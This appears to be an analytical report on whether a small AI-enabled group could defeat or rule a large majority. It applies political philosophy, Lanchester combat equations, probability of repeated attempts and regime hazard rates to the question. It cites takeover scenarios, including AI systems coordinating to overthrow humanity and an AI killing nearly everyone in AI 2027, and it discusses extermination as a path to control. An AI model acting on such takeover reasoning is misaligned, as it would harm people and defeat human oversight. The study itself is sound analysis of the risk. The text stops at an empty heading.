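# Can a Small Group with Advanced Technology Defeat a Large Majority? The Argument and the Record of Asymmetric Conflict

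## The claim that the many win in the end

Small groups have often ruled populations many times their size, and populations have often overthrown such groups. Political philosophers have long asked how the few rule the many, and military historians have asked how small armies beat large ones. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in both questions. Some researchers fear that a few people controlling very capable AI systems could seize one or more states with almost no help from anyone else. Others reply that billions of people would eventually overcome any such group, because they have numbers and time and need to find only one weakness.

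A technological asymmetry is a gap in weapons, organisation or knowledge so large that two sides of equal size would not be evenly matched. An AI-enabled minority is a small group of people who hold power through AI systems that others lack or cannot match. It might be a president's inner circle, the leadership of a company or a faction in an army. An asymmetric war is a war between sides of very unequal power, though each dataset uses its own measure of power and its own threshold.

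### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the answer runs like this:

1. The majority is far larger than the minority.
2. Its size lets it make many separate attempts to end the minority's rule.
3. One fatal weakness is enough. A fatal weakness is a single flaw whose exploitation ends the minority's rule, as opposed to one that only does it damage.
4. The minority cannot close every such weakness.
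5. The majority has unlimited time.
6. Therefore the majority eventually wins.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. The idea usually appears in a sentence or two, and no particular author should be held responsible for this version.

The majority has more people, but how much fighting strength this gives it is an open question. Mathematical models of battle address it by calculating how much better a small force's weapons must be to cancel a given advantage in numbers. The conquests of the sixteenth century and the colonial wars of the nineteenth provide real cases. They also raise doubt about whom to count on each side, because some members of the majority fight, govern or work for the ruling minority. These collaborators did much of the fighting in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The history of later ruling minorities offers evidence about how many collaborators a small group can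 recruit and how long it can keep them.

A large population also doesn't automatically make many attempts. Somebody has to organise each one without getting caught, and trying the same doomed plan a thousand times gives little more chance of success than trying it once. Statistics of coups and mass uprisings give a rough idea of how often attempts succeed once launched. They miss the attempts that never get that far, and the recent use of drones and AI surveillance bears on how many of those there are.

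The claim that the many win in the end requires more than the plausible premise that every system of rule has flaws. Some remaining flaw must be fatal, and somebody must find it and use it while it is still open. Rebels who black out the capital for a week have found a weakness, but the minority may repair it and guard it better. Probability theory gives the conditions under which repeated attempts make success nearly certain. Experiments in which a weaker party looks for one flaw in a superior system test whether such flaws exist and how hard they are to find.

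That leaves time. Students of political regimes use the hazard rate, the chance that a regime still standing falls in the next period, usually the next year. If the hazard rate never drops below some fixed level above zero, however low, the regime is certain to fall in the long run. If it shrinks fast enough from year to year, there is a real chance that the regime never falls at all. So the word "eventually" depends on which way the hazard rate moves as a regime ages, and the life spans of past ruling minorities are the evidence on that. (Even a certain fall may be little comfort if it takes three hundred years.)

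### Who argues this about AI

Much of the writing on AI and the seizure of power is about AI systems that take power for themselves, rather than a group of humans who use AI to take it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes the two cases and addresses the first. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, also addresses the first, starting from the premise that AI systems coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.

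An AI-enabled minority is still made up of people. They sleep, grow old, quarrel and have relatives among the people they rule, and any of them might change sides. AI systems acting for themselves would lack most of those weaknesses. An argument about such systems applies to a human minority only if it depends on something both would have, such as better weapons or a head start over everyone else.

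Among named writers, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes closest to making this argument, and his version is of this transferable kind. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI system kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He thinks this is inconsistent, because if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He also expects other AI systems to find the bugs in critical software before attackers do, and he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and helps them resist manipulation.

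Buterin's argument differs slightly from the one in the premises above. He claims that the majority would have more than its numbers to rely on, not that numbers alone would let it find a way through. His view of computer security also counts against the premise that the minority cannot close every weakness. He believes that the contest between attackers and defenders ends up strongly favouring the defender, and a minority in power has systems to defend too.

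His argument also requires that local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security without being puppets of the leading AI. That AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He grants that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. But an AI-enabled minority is by definition a group whose systems others lack or cannot match, so the case he sets aside is the hard one for this report's question. His essay is best read as an argument for early diffusion, the spread of a weapon or technique from the side that had it first to its opponents. He calls his arguments speculative.

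Timothy B. Lee sees an even earlier obstacle in building an army. In a discussion of one of his articles in the newsletter Understanding AI, he imagines an AI trying to do this with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Large factories would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Employees would work out what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would first need ports and airfields. Small hidden workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concludes that any non-state actor that tried would be noticed and stopped. One of his readers adds that people would drop their own quarrels if they faced an outside threat.

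Both points are weaker against humans who start from inside a state. A faction that already runs the government can issue its own permits, and people expect a government to have arms factories. Such a faction is also not an outside threat in the reader's sense, since it has compatriots, a party and jobs to hand out.

*The window for political revolution is closing soon*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the bluntest statement of the idea that numbers win, but argues that it will soon stop being true. In its example, a crowd rushes a soldier, who shoots some of them, and the rest reach him before he can reload. The essay says the crowd matters mostly for its effect on the other guards, who bring the regime down by changing sides once they think it is finished. It predicts that such defection, in which soldiers, police or officials refuse the ruler's orders or change sides,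 will disappear after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

### La Boétie, Hobbes and Hume

The idea that rulers keep power only while their subjects obey goes back at least to *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which Étienne de La Boétie, later a judge at Bordeaux, wrote as a student around 1550. French Protestants printed it in the 1570s to use against the crown. La Boétie asks how a million people come to serve one man who has two eyes and two hands like anyone else. He argues that the ruler must borrow from his subjects the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them, so they need not attack him to be free: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

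If that is right, the ruler's fatal weakness is his dependence on his subjects' obedience. Each subject can withhold a share of it, and the ruler can never remove this weakness because he cannot do without their service. No later version of the argument identifies a more plausible fatal weakness.

But La Boétie's essay also contains much of the case against this claim. He concedes that a nation beaten in war may have to obey, and tells it to be patient. He thinks time helps the ruler, because the first generation submits to force but those born afterwards serve willingly, having known nothing else. He also doubts that the majority is all on one side. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, he writes, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold offices under the six hundred, and by the end of the chain millions have some stake in the regime. The figures are rhetorical, but they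 describe a country in which nearly as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. In such a country, the head count in the opening premise means much less than it seems to.

He also notes that Roman emperors' guards killed more emperors than they saved. But these killings did not end imperial rule, and the argument requires a fatal flaw that ends the rule itself.

The same gap appears in the best-known sentence on the subject, from chapter 13 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery". Hobbes holds that people are by nature roughly equal, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by banding together with others in the same danger. His sentence contains both parts of the modern argument, the hidden weakness and the advantage of numbers.

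Hobbes drew a different conclusion from it. Because anyone can kill anyone, nobody is safe, so it is reasonable for each person to master as many others as possible until no remaining power could endanger him. Vulnerability is thus a motive for seizing power as well as an obstacle to keeping it. Hobbes also excluded science from his claim that people are equal in mind, since he says very few people have it, and only in a few things. An AI-enabled minority would owe its position to the kind of knowledge he excluded.

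In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume found nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many, given that "Force is always on the side of the governed". He reasoned that rulers must therefore depend on opinion, by which he meant the belief that the government is useful, that it has a right to power, and that it upholds property rights. Fear is secondary, because one man's physical strength does not reach far, so a tyrant needs helpers who obey him for some other reason to frighten the rest. In Hume's example, a sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, through their beliefs.

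Hume's explanation of how the few govern the many fits every government he could have known, but it depends on weapons needing people to carry them. One man commanding machines that obey him would no longer be limited by his own physical strength. He might still need engineers, suppliers and a few trusted officers, and he would have to lead them by opinion. It is unclear whether he would also need an equivalent of the Mamluks, soldiers whose loyalty he had to keep, and this is where the new technology challenges Hume's argument.

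### Winning, ruling and exterminating

All three writers do not clearly distinguish between three outcomes that the word "wins" can cover. Battlefield victory means destroying or dispersing the opposing armed force. Lasting control means making a population obey year after year, and it can fail even after every battle has been won. Extermination means killing the majority, or so many of them that the survivors can neither serve nor resist. Hobbes could have drawn these distinctions, since he writes that enemies try to "destroy or subdue" one another, and that war, like bad weather, is a period when fighting is likely rather than the fighting itself.

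Suppose a company with 3,000 staff and a fleet of autonomous drones invades an island of two million people for its copper. It defeats the island's army of 40,000 in ten days. Then the miners stay at home, or turn up and work badly. Every few weeks somebody damages the railway to the port. Half the local officials on the company's payroll pass information to the rebels. The drones can kill anyone they can see, but their operators cannot tell which miners damaged the track. After seven years the copper does not cover the cost of holding the island, and the company leaves without having lost a battle.

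An insurgency defeated the company. An insurgency is a long armed struggle by a non-state group against the authority in place, usually by guerrilla methods. The insurgency succeeded because the company needed the miners and could not easily tell fighters from the civilians they lived among, which is known as the identification problem.

If the company had machines to mine the copper, the strike would cost it nothing. It would no longer have to know who damaged the track, because it would have no use for anyone living near the railway and could drive out or kill them all. A minority that does not need the majority alive does not have to rule it. The minority may have as many weaknesses as before, but the argument's premise that the majority has unlimited time fails, because people who have been killed cannot make further attempts.

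Every ruler in history has depended on other people to some extent, so La Boétie and Hume could take that dependence for granted. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of work by Tom Davidson and others, suggests that AI could do the jobs of strikers and even of the coup's own supporters. How much of the historical record still applies depends on how far AI can replace these people.

A small group that could exterminate the majority would not necessarily do so, for two reasons. Having no need of people is not a reason to kill them, and a human minority has relatives and scruples that a machine might lack. Extermination is also harder than winning a battle, because a few per cent of survivors with a grievance can be a great many people. Buterin makes a similar point about AI systems, and it applies to human attackers too. He roughly estimates that cleaner air, early detection and stronger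 immunity could together cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold, and he argues that such defences can be useful without guaranteeing anyone's survival. A high probability that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an attacker who already holds a strong position and has much to lose.

A small group could also take power from the majority without ruling or killing them. Bales distinguishes domination, in which somebody holds illegitimate power over others' actions, from incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. He applies the terms to AI systems, but they also fit a human minority. Such a group could disenfranchise billions of people without commanding them. It would keep its mines, power stations and data centres and leave everyone else to get by on what remained.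 It would still have to defend those places, year after year, against people with good reason to want them back, but it would not have to make anyone work.

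## Battle models that weigh numbers against quality

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester derived a formula that gives a first estimate of how much better a small force must be to beat a large one. He wanted to explain why commanders should keep their forces together. He reasoned that a man with a sword or axe fights whoever stands in front of him, so about equal numbers on the two sides are striking blows at any moment, however many men a general brings. Guns, however, allow ten thousand men to fire at one man at the same time.

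### The square law and the linear law

Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on the two sides. Let a be the rate at which one of A's fighters puts opponents out of action, and b the same rate for B's. When everyone aims at a visible opponent, each side's losses are proportional to the other side's numbers:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides −abAB. The left-hand sides are then half the rates at which aA² and bB² change. So those two quantities shrink at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant until one of them reaches zero. A therefore wins if aA² is greater than bB² at the start, a result known as the square law. Numbers count so heavily because a side that doubles its size doubles its fire and also halves the fire that each of its members faces.

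In Lanchester's example, a force of 1,000 fights 1,000 equally good opponents who arrive in two groups of 500, one after the other. It destroys both groups and loses 293 men. If the groups had arrived together, the fight would have been even.

The linear law covers hand-to-hand fighting, where each duel has the same odds however many people are waiting behind. It also covers fire at an area, such as shelling a ridge that the enemy is somewhere on. More people on the ridge means more hits per shell, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

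dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the force sizes and leaves a constant ratio of losses. A wins if aA is greater than bB, and concentrating forces brings no benefit.

The same two armies can fight under either law. Lanchester imagines 100 machine-gunners, each with the firepower of sixteen riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at a general area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and run out first. If they charge to close range and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000. The riflemen then win because six of them can fire at each gunner.

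### How much better the few would have to be

The key ratio is a/b, the effectiveness of one member of the small group relative to one member of the large group. It includes protection as well as firepower. A machine could be 640,000 times as effective as a person by shooting 800 times as well and being 800 times as hard to destroy.

The table gives the break-even value of that ratio for two fights and for versions of the second in which only one person in a thousand fights at any one time.

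| Fight | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 million machines against 8 billion people, all at once | 640,000 | 800 |
| The same, with 8 million people in the field and a replacement for each one lost | about 1,280 | 800 |
| The same, with 1,000 waves of 8 million people, one after another | 640 | 800 |
| The same, with only one wave of 8 million ever fighting | 0.64 | 0.8 |

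The figure of 640,000 assumes that every person on Earth, infants included, is shooting at the machines from the first minute, which nobody could arrange. If people come in waves of 8 million, the quality advantage the machines need falls a thousandfold, to 640. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the general result that a force fighting in N successive parts has one Nth of the strength it would have together. The requirement is then below the linear figure, because the 10 million machines outnumber each wave and the square law favors them. If the first wave's defeat deters everyone else from fighting, the machines can be slightly worse fighters than people and still win.

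This matters for the premise that a majority can make many separate attempts. In open battle, separate attempts are the worst way to use numbers. Lanchester took the idea to its limit and found that a stream of very small detachments, however many people it contained in total, would add practically nothing to an army's strength. He made an exception for small forces that hide or dig in. (An attempt to find a fatal weakness need not be a battle at all, so his result does not touch sabotage or a palace plot.)

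Even with everyone present, the square law may be the wrong law for a fight this lopsided. MacKay points out that only a limited number of people in a crowd can attack each opponent at once, while the opponent can hardly miss. He therefore makes the smaller side's losses depend only on its own numbers. If 1,000 fighters face 100,000 enemies and each fighter is 1,000 times as effective as each enemy, then under the square law the crowd destroys the fighters and loses only about 5,000 people. In MacKay's version, the crowd is down to about 670 by the time the 1,000 are down to 500. He warns that his equations suit only the early stages and that the smaller side may still lose later, but 500 fighters of that quality would beat 670 opponents under either of Lanchester's laws.

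So which law applies can matter more than the quality of the weapons. The answer depends on how many of the majority can attack the same machine at the same time with a useful weapon.

### What the equations leave out

Under both laws, each side fights to its last member, but real armies usually break much sooner. Suppose the 100,000 give up after losing a tenth of their number, and the 1,000 never give up. The 1,000 then need to be 1,900 times as effective under the square law, instead of 10,000 times, and 10 times as effective under the linear law, instead of 100 times. Machines do not panic, so an AI-enabled minority would probably gain from this, although the people who command the machines might lose their nerve.

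The equations also leave out supply, so every fighter in them has endless ammunition, fuel and power. In practice, a machine can't fight without electricity, however well designed it is, and a minority that relied on machines would have to guard its power stations and factories. On the other hand, working factories could replace lost machines within weeks, while the majority would need about twenty years to raise a new adult.

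If the small group has weapons to which the majority cannot reply, b is zero, A never shrinks, and aA² exceeds bB² however large B is. The size of the majority then affects only how long the fight lasts. Superior range can nearly prevent a reply, as at Omdurman in 1898, where rifles and artillery stopped most of the attackers before they could use their own weapons. Surprise can prevent one for a few hours, which may be enough if the first attack destroys most of the forces that could have hit back.

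Concealment has the opposite effect. MacKay notes that under area fire, a force's strength is inversely proportional to the area over which its enemy is spread. Fighters from the majority who hide among civilians can aim at the minority's machines, which they can see, but the minority has to use unaimed fire unless its sensors can distinguish fighters from civilians.

### How well the laws fit real battles

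Analysts have compared the laws with records of real battles since the 1950s and have mostly found a poor fit. An early study of Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1945, found a reasonable fit to American casualties. But D. Willard's 1962 study of battles from 1618 to 1905 estimated an exponent that should be 0 if the square law holds, 1 if the linear law holds, and in between for a mixture. The estimates fell between −0.27 and −0.87, which taken literally means that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties.

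In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, which also reports those two studies, Fain (1977) repeated Willard's calculation on sixty short engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44 and got an exponent of −0.59. When Fain replaced the head count with a score that allowed for weapons, terrain, weather and sometimes morale and leadership, the exponent rose to 0.47, inside the expected range. The correlation was still only 0.30, and Fain conceded that the change somewhat distorted Lanchester's idea. The ratio of the two forces was not a good guide to who won in either set of battles.

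Daily records later became available for two large Second World War battles, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45. With these, analysts could also test a third rule, the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted the data particularly well, or consistently better than the others. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, collected the results of several such studies. The table shows R², the share of the variation in daily losses that each law accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

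| Data | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, soldiers only | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, by either measure | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only those fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, split into four phases of attack and defence | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

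The model in the last row reached 0.8, but so did a much cruder model that used only the average losses in each phase. Knowing who was attacking what kind of position was as informative as knowing how many soldiers there were. Pincombe and colleagues found a possible reason in the ammunition records. Lanchester's equations for gunfire assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, but from the fourth day of the battle to the fourteenth, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired had no relation to the number of German soldiers in action.

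More recent work gives the square law little support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a negative R² for the law on German strength at Kursk, meaning that a flat average would have predicted better, though the law did well in one test on Iwo Jima. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, including the Kursk and Ardennes studies, none of which could establish the law. Lanchester expected it to suit air combat especially well, because aircraft can attack a single target from every direction. Horwood, MacKay and Price found that it did not fit the several air campaigns they examined, and that attackers and defenders followed different patterns.

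MacKay defends the model by arguing that its equations describe constant, indiscriminate slaughter, the kind of battle in which people are least likely to keep accurate daily records. Battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements. This is a fair defence, and it may explain why the model fit Iwo Jima better, since that was a continuous fight on a small island. But a fight between a global population and a scattered minority would be much more like a string of small engagements than like Iwo Jima.

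The results do not show that numbers are useless. *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) studied battles of the American Civil War and found that the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged. Soldiers who never got into action made little difference. This supports replacing the 8 billion in the table with the number of people who could fight at once.

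All these tests use battles between armies of roughly similar kinds. Most of Fain's engagements had force ratios between 1.5 and 4, and nobody has tested the laws at 800 to 1. The square law generally overstates how much numbers matter even in ordinary battles, so 640,000 is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

### Biddle on how armies use what they have

Neither numbers nor equipment predicts results very well. Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), argues that much of the difference comes from force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its people and weapons. Since about 1900, weapons have been deadly enough to destroy any force in the open. Armies survive by using what he calls the modern system, which combines cover, concealment, dispersal, covering fire, and small units that move independently. An army that has mastered these methods loses surprisingly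 little to better weapons, while one that has not is fully exposed to them and suffers more with each improvement. On this account, superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, because an exposed army is destroyed before it can use its numerical advantage.

Biddle's account mostly counts against the majority. Billions of people have no training in the modern system, which even professional armies find hard to learn. If they massed in the open, they would be the exposed force he describes. But small groups from the majority that learned to hide and disperse could remove much of the minority's technological advantage without comparable technology of their own.

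Biddle accepts that numbers or technology can overwhelm skill, a point that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006) makes against a simpler reading of him. He thinks the American-led coalition's technology would probably have beaten Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War however either side had fought. His main argument therefore does not cover cases where one side has a large enough advantage in weapons, and an AI-enabled minority might have such an advantage.

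Other scholars defend material strength more generally. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and found relative military capability the strongest and most consistent. This is real evidence for the importance of material strength, although the comparison did not include force employment, and a war gives the stronger side many chances to replace what it loses in a badly fought battle. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* holds that richer states field more effective forces and that development seems to be the main cause of effectiveness. If so, skill in using an army depends partly on a productive economy, and a minority whose machines did most of the world's work might have the advantage in skill as well as in equipment.

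### From battlefield victory to control

In these models, a small force can beat a far larger one in battle without any absurd assumption, provided that few of its opponents can engage it at once or that their weapons hardly affect it. The majority's numbers would matter again mainly if it had weapons that could damage the machines and a way to use them together. The models cannot be used to estimate the small force's chance of winning, because nobody knows the values of a and b for forces that do not yet exist, and the laws predict badly even when the values are known.

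These models can't show whether a small force can keep lasting control, because they leave out the task of governing people. The equations stop when A or B reaches zero, and B counts only fighters. In the copper island example, B is the defeated army of 40,000 and excludes the islanders whose resistance later drove the company out. A soldier who throws away his rifle and goes home also drops out of the count as if he had died, though he can fight again the next year. Evidence on how many soldiers a ruler needs per thousand inhabitants comes from occupations and insurgencies, not battles.

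## How likely repeated attempts are to find one fatal weakness

Attacking in small groups wastes a large force's numbers in open battle, but it can help in a search for a fatal weakness, because a thousand groups can each try something different and only one has to succeed. This part of the majority's case depends on a short formula and several assumptions that are easy to miss.

### The chance of at least one success

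Let p be the chance that one attempt ends the minority's rule, and let n be the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and three million give 95 per cent. As long as the chance per attempt is above zero and never falls, enough attempts make success nearly certain.

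Three million attempts would be hard to reach even with eight billion people, because a serious attempt may need hundreds of people and years of preparation. If each failed attempt killed a hundred people, three million failures would kill 300 million, and each new group would have to volunteer after seeing what happened to the ones before.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applies similar reasoning to software. In its example, an attacker and a defender both look for bugs in a large product. After a year the defender has found 100,000 and the attacker has found one, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug, which implies about a million bugs in all. Anderson concludes that even a modestly funded attacker can break anything large and complex, provided it has so many flaws that different searchers find different ones. Large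 software may well meet that condition, but a regime may have very few fatal flaws, or none.

### Attempts that fail together

Suppose there is a probability q that the regime has no fatal weakness at all. If it has none, every attempt fails, so the chance of success becomes:

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

This can never exceed 1 − q. If q is 40 per cent, a billion attempts cannot raise the total above 60 per cent.

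An average chance of one in a million per attempt can describe two very different situations. In the first, every regime of some type has a flaw that each attempt has a one in a million chance of finding. In the second, only one such regime in a hundred has a flaw, but each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance of finding it. The probability that at least one of a million attempts on a regime would succeed is 63 per cent in the first situation and 1 per cent in the second.

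Nobody trying to overthrow a regime knows q, but a run of failures is evidence about it. Suppose the odds are even at the start that a fatal weakness exists, and that each attempt would find it one time in a million. After three million failures, the probability that it exists is down to about 5 per cent. Believers in the majority's eventual victory tend to treat each failure as one more ticket in a lottery that somebody must win. It is also a reason to suspect that the lottery has no prize. (The discovery of a flaw in very strong Go programs is some evidence on the other side, since few people had expected one.)

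Attempts can also fail together for more ordinary reasons, for example because many groups copy the same plan or talk over a messaging service that the regime reads.

### Layers, repairs and lessons

A plot might have to escape the informers, get past the guards and then stop the ruler's deputies from taking over. If each of these defences fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all three fail one time in a million. A minority can therefore be very hard to remove even if each of its defences is fairly weak.

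Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* disputes the saying that an attacker needs only one flaw to defeat a computer system. It argues that defenders can make an attack harder without removing any flaws. Confining a program so that a flaw in it exposes little else can force an attacker to combine several flaws, and detecting an intruder and responding quickly limits how long the intruder has to act.

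Multiplying the chances for each layer understates the majority's chance of success if the layers share a weakness. If an official who can open all three layers helps in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of success is about one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Multiplying also understates the chance if attackers can keep their progress between attempts. Attackers who get through one layer and stay there unnoticed while they work on the next need about a hundred tries per layer on average, or 300 in all, instead of a million.

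However, defenders may fix a flaw before attackers can use it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for a software flaw as a race in which the attacker and the defender each have a constant discovery rate. If the defender's rate is nine times the attacker's, the attacker wins one race in ten. More time does not improve those odds, because the race ends as soon as either side finds the flaw. Even if the attacker wins, the defender can later repair the compromised system. The attacker in this model also sees the defences before deciding how much effort to put in, so strong defences could reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

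The defender can learn from failed attempts, too. A regime that survives an uprising learns who joined it and which of the regime's own officers hesitated. If the first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next, the chance that at least one succeeds stays below 19 per cent, however many attempts follow. The majority can also learn from failure if enough of the people involved survive to pass the lesson on.

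### What "eventually" depends on

Applying the same reasoning to years instead of attempts gives a hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime falls in a given year. If people make 20,000 independent attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the hazard rate is about 2 per cent. If it stays at 2 per cent, 64 per cent of regimes fall within 50 years, and the share approaches 100 per cent as more time passes.

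Another regime's hazard rate might start at 10 per cent and shrink by a fifth each year, to 8 per cent, then 6.4 per cent, and so on. Such regimes are much more fragile at first, but about 60 per cent of them never fall, because their hazard rates for all future years add up to only 50 percentage points. A regime is certain to fall if this sum grows without limit, but it may last for ever if the sum is finite and its fall is not certain in any single year.

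In an intermediate case, the hazard rate is 10 per cent divided by the regime's age in years, so it falls to 5 per cent in the second year and 1 per cent in the tenth. The sum of the yearly rates grows without limit, so every such regime eventually falls, but it can take an extremely long time.

| Hazard rate | Standing after 10 years | After 50 | After 100 | After 500 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
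| Constant 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| 10%, shrinking by a fifth each year | 63% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% divided by age in years | 74% | 63% | 59% | 50% | 0% |

In the last row, a tenth of the regimes would still be standing after about five billion years.

A human minority faces at least one hazard that does not obviously shrink, the death of its leaders. If it replaces its leader every thirty years, with a 10 per cent chance of collapse each time, it is more likely than not to have collapsed after seven successions, or 210 years. The minority could avoid this only by making successions safer, or perhaps by leaving machines to carry out a dead leader's instructions.

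The record of real regimes can show whether older ones fall less often, but a lower rate among them would not by itself prove that regimes get safer with age. If half of all regimes have a constant annual hazard rate of 10 per cent and the other half a constant 1 per cent, the average starts at 5.5 per cent. After twenty years it drops to about 2.2 per cent, even though no regime has become safer, because most of the fragile ones have fallen by then.

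### Garfinkel and Dafoe on rising investment

The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on how much effort each side makes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment in step. In their model of software flaws, N is the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

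min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each put in one unit of effort, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws on average. With five units each, the average reaches its maximum of 2.5. With nine units each it falls back to 0.9, and with ten it is zero, because the defender has found every flaw and extra attackers achieve nothing. Anderson's example fits the formula too, since a million flaws, 100,000 units of defence and one of attack also give 0.9. His attacker does well because the defender, despite all that testing, has found only a tenth of the flaws.

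Their model of a ground invasion behaves the same way. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so it has to spread its troops along the front, while the attacker can mass at a few points. In their example, the front has ten points, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If one unit is the largest force that fits at one point, 1.2 units get through when each side has two or three units, but none get through when each side has five. In 1944, the Allies used disinformation to keep German forces spread over many possible landing places, and exploited the resulting gaps at Normandy.

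Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern. When investment is low, the attacker must be able to find points that the defender has covered poorly. When investment is high, the defender must be able to cover every point fully, and full coverage of a point must stop an attack there. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere and do some real damage if it gets through anywhere.

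Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. Interceptors miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of them because they would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure whether drone swarms meet the conditions, since defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

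An AI-enabled minority's chances therefore depend heavily on whether it can cover everything that matters. It might cover its own software but not the air above its power stations. If its coverage is incomplete, more effort on both sides could help the majority. The model is also limited to a single round in which nobody adds new flaws, whereas a regime that keeps changing its systems keeps creating new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they did not explore this in depth.

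Later work on computer security adds some doubts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders benefit only if they invest, though a ruling minority would have strong reasons to do so. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers can use AI to degrade existing defences. The more the defender invests, the more attackers gain by degrading those defences, and the defender's early advantage can erode. A minority that relied on AI for its protection would have to protect the AI as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more, and says the balance is likely to depend partly on who has access to the models. That would favour a minority with AI, at least until the technology spread.

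### When the minority needs only one success

The saying that an attacker needs only one success is usually applied to the majority, but it also applies to the minority. The majority has to organise before it can attack, and it has to keep its plans secret while it does. The minority needs only one informer or one intercepted message to break up a plot.

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to conspiracies. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of betraying the plot, a conspiracy of 300 people has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one traitor. Adding members therefore strengthens a plot but also makes it more likely to fail before it starts. Similarly, a plan with twenty steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of detection, has only a 12 per cent chance of going undetected. An open strike avoids this problem because it has no secret to betray, although its organisers may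 have planned it in secret.

Breaking up one plot does not end resistance. To end it with a single success, the minority would also have to leave the majority unable to organise again.

The argument that repeated attempts eventually succeed can also apply to small groups, which can keep trying to seize power just as majorities can keep trying to take it back. Suppose that in any free year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a small group seizes power, and that its rule then has a fixed chance of ending each year. Every such regime eventually falls, and another small group eventually seizes power, but the share of time spent under minority rule depends on how quickly each regime ends. If the yearly chance of ending is 2 per cent, the country spends about 5 per cent of its history under such groups in the long run. If it is 0.01 per cent, the share is about 91 per cent.

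### Assassination as a test

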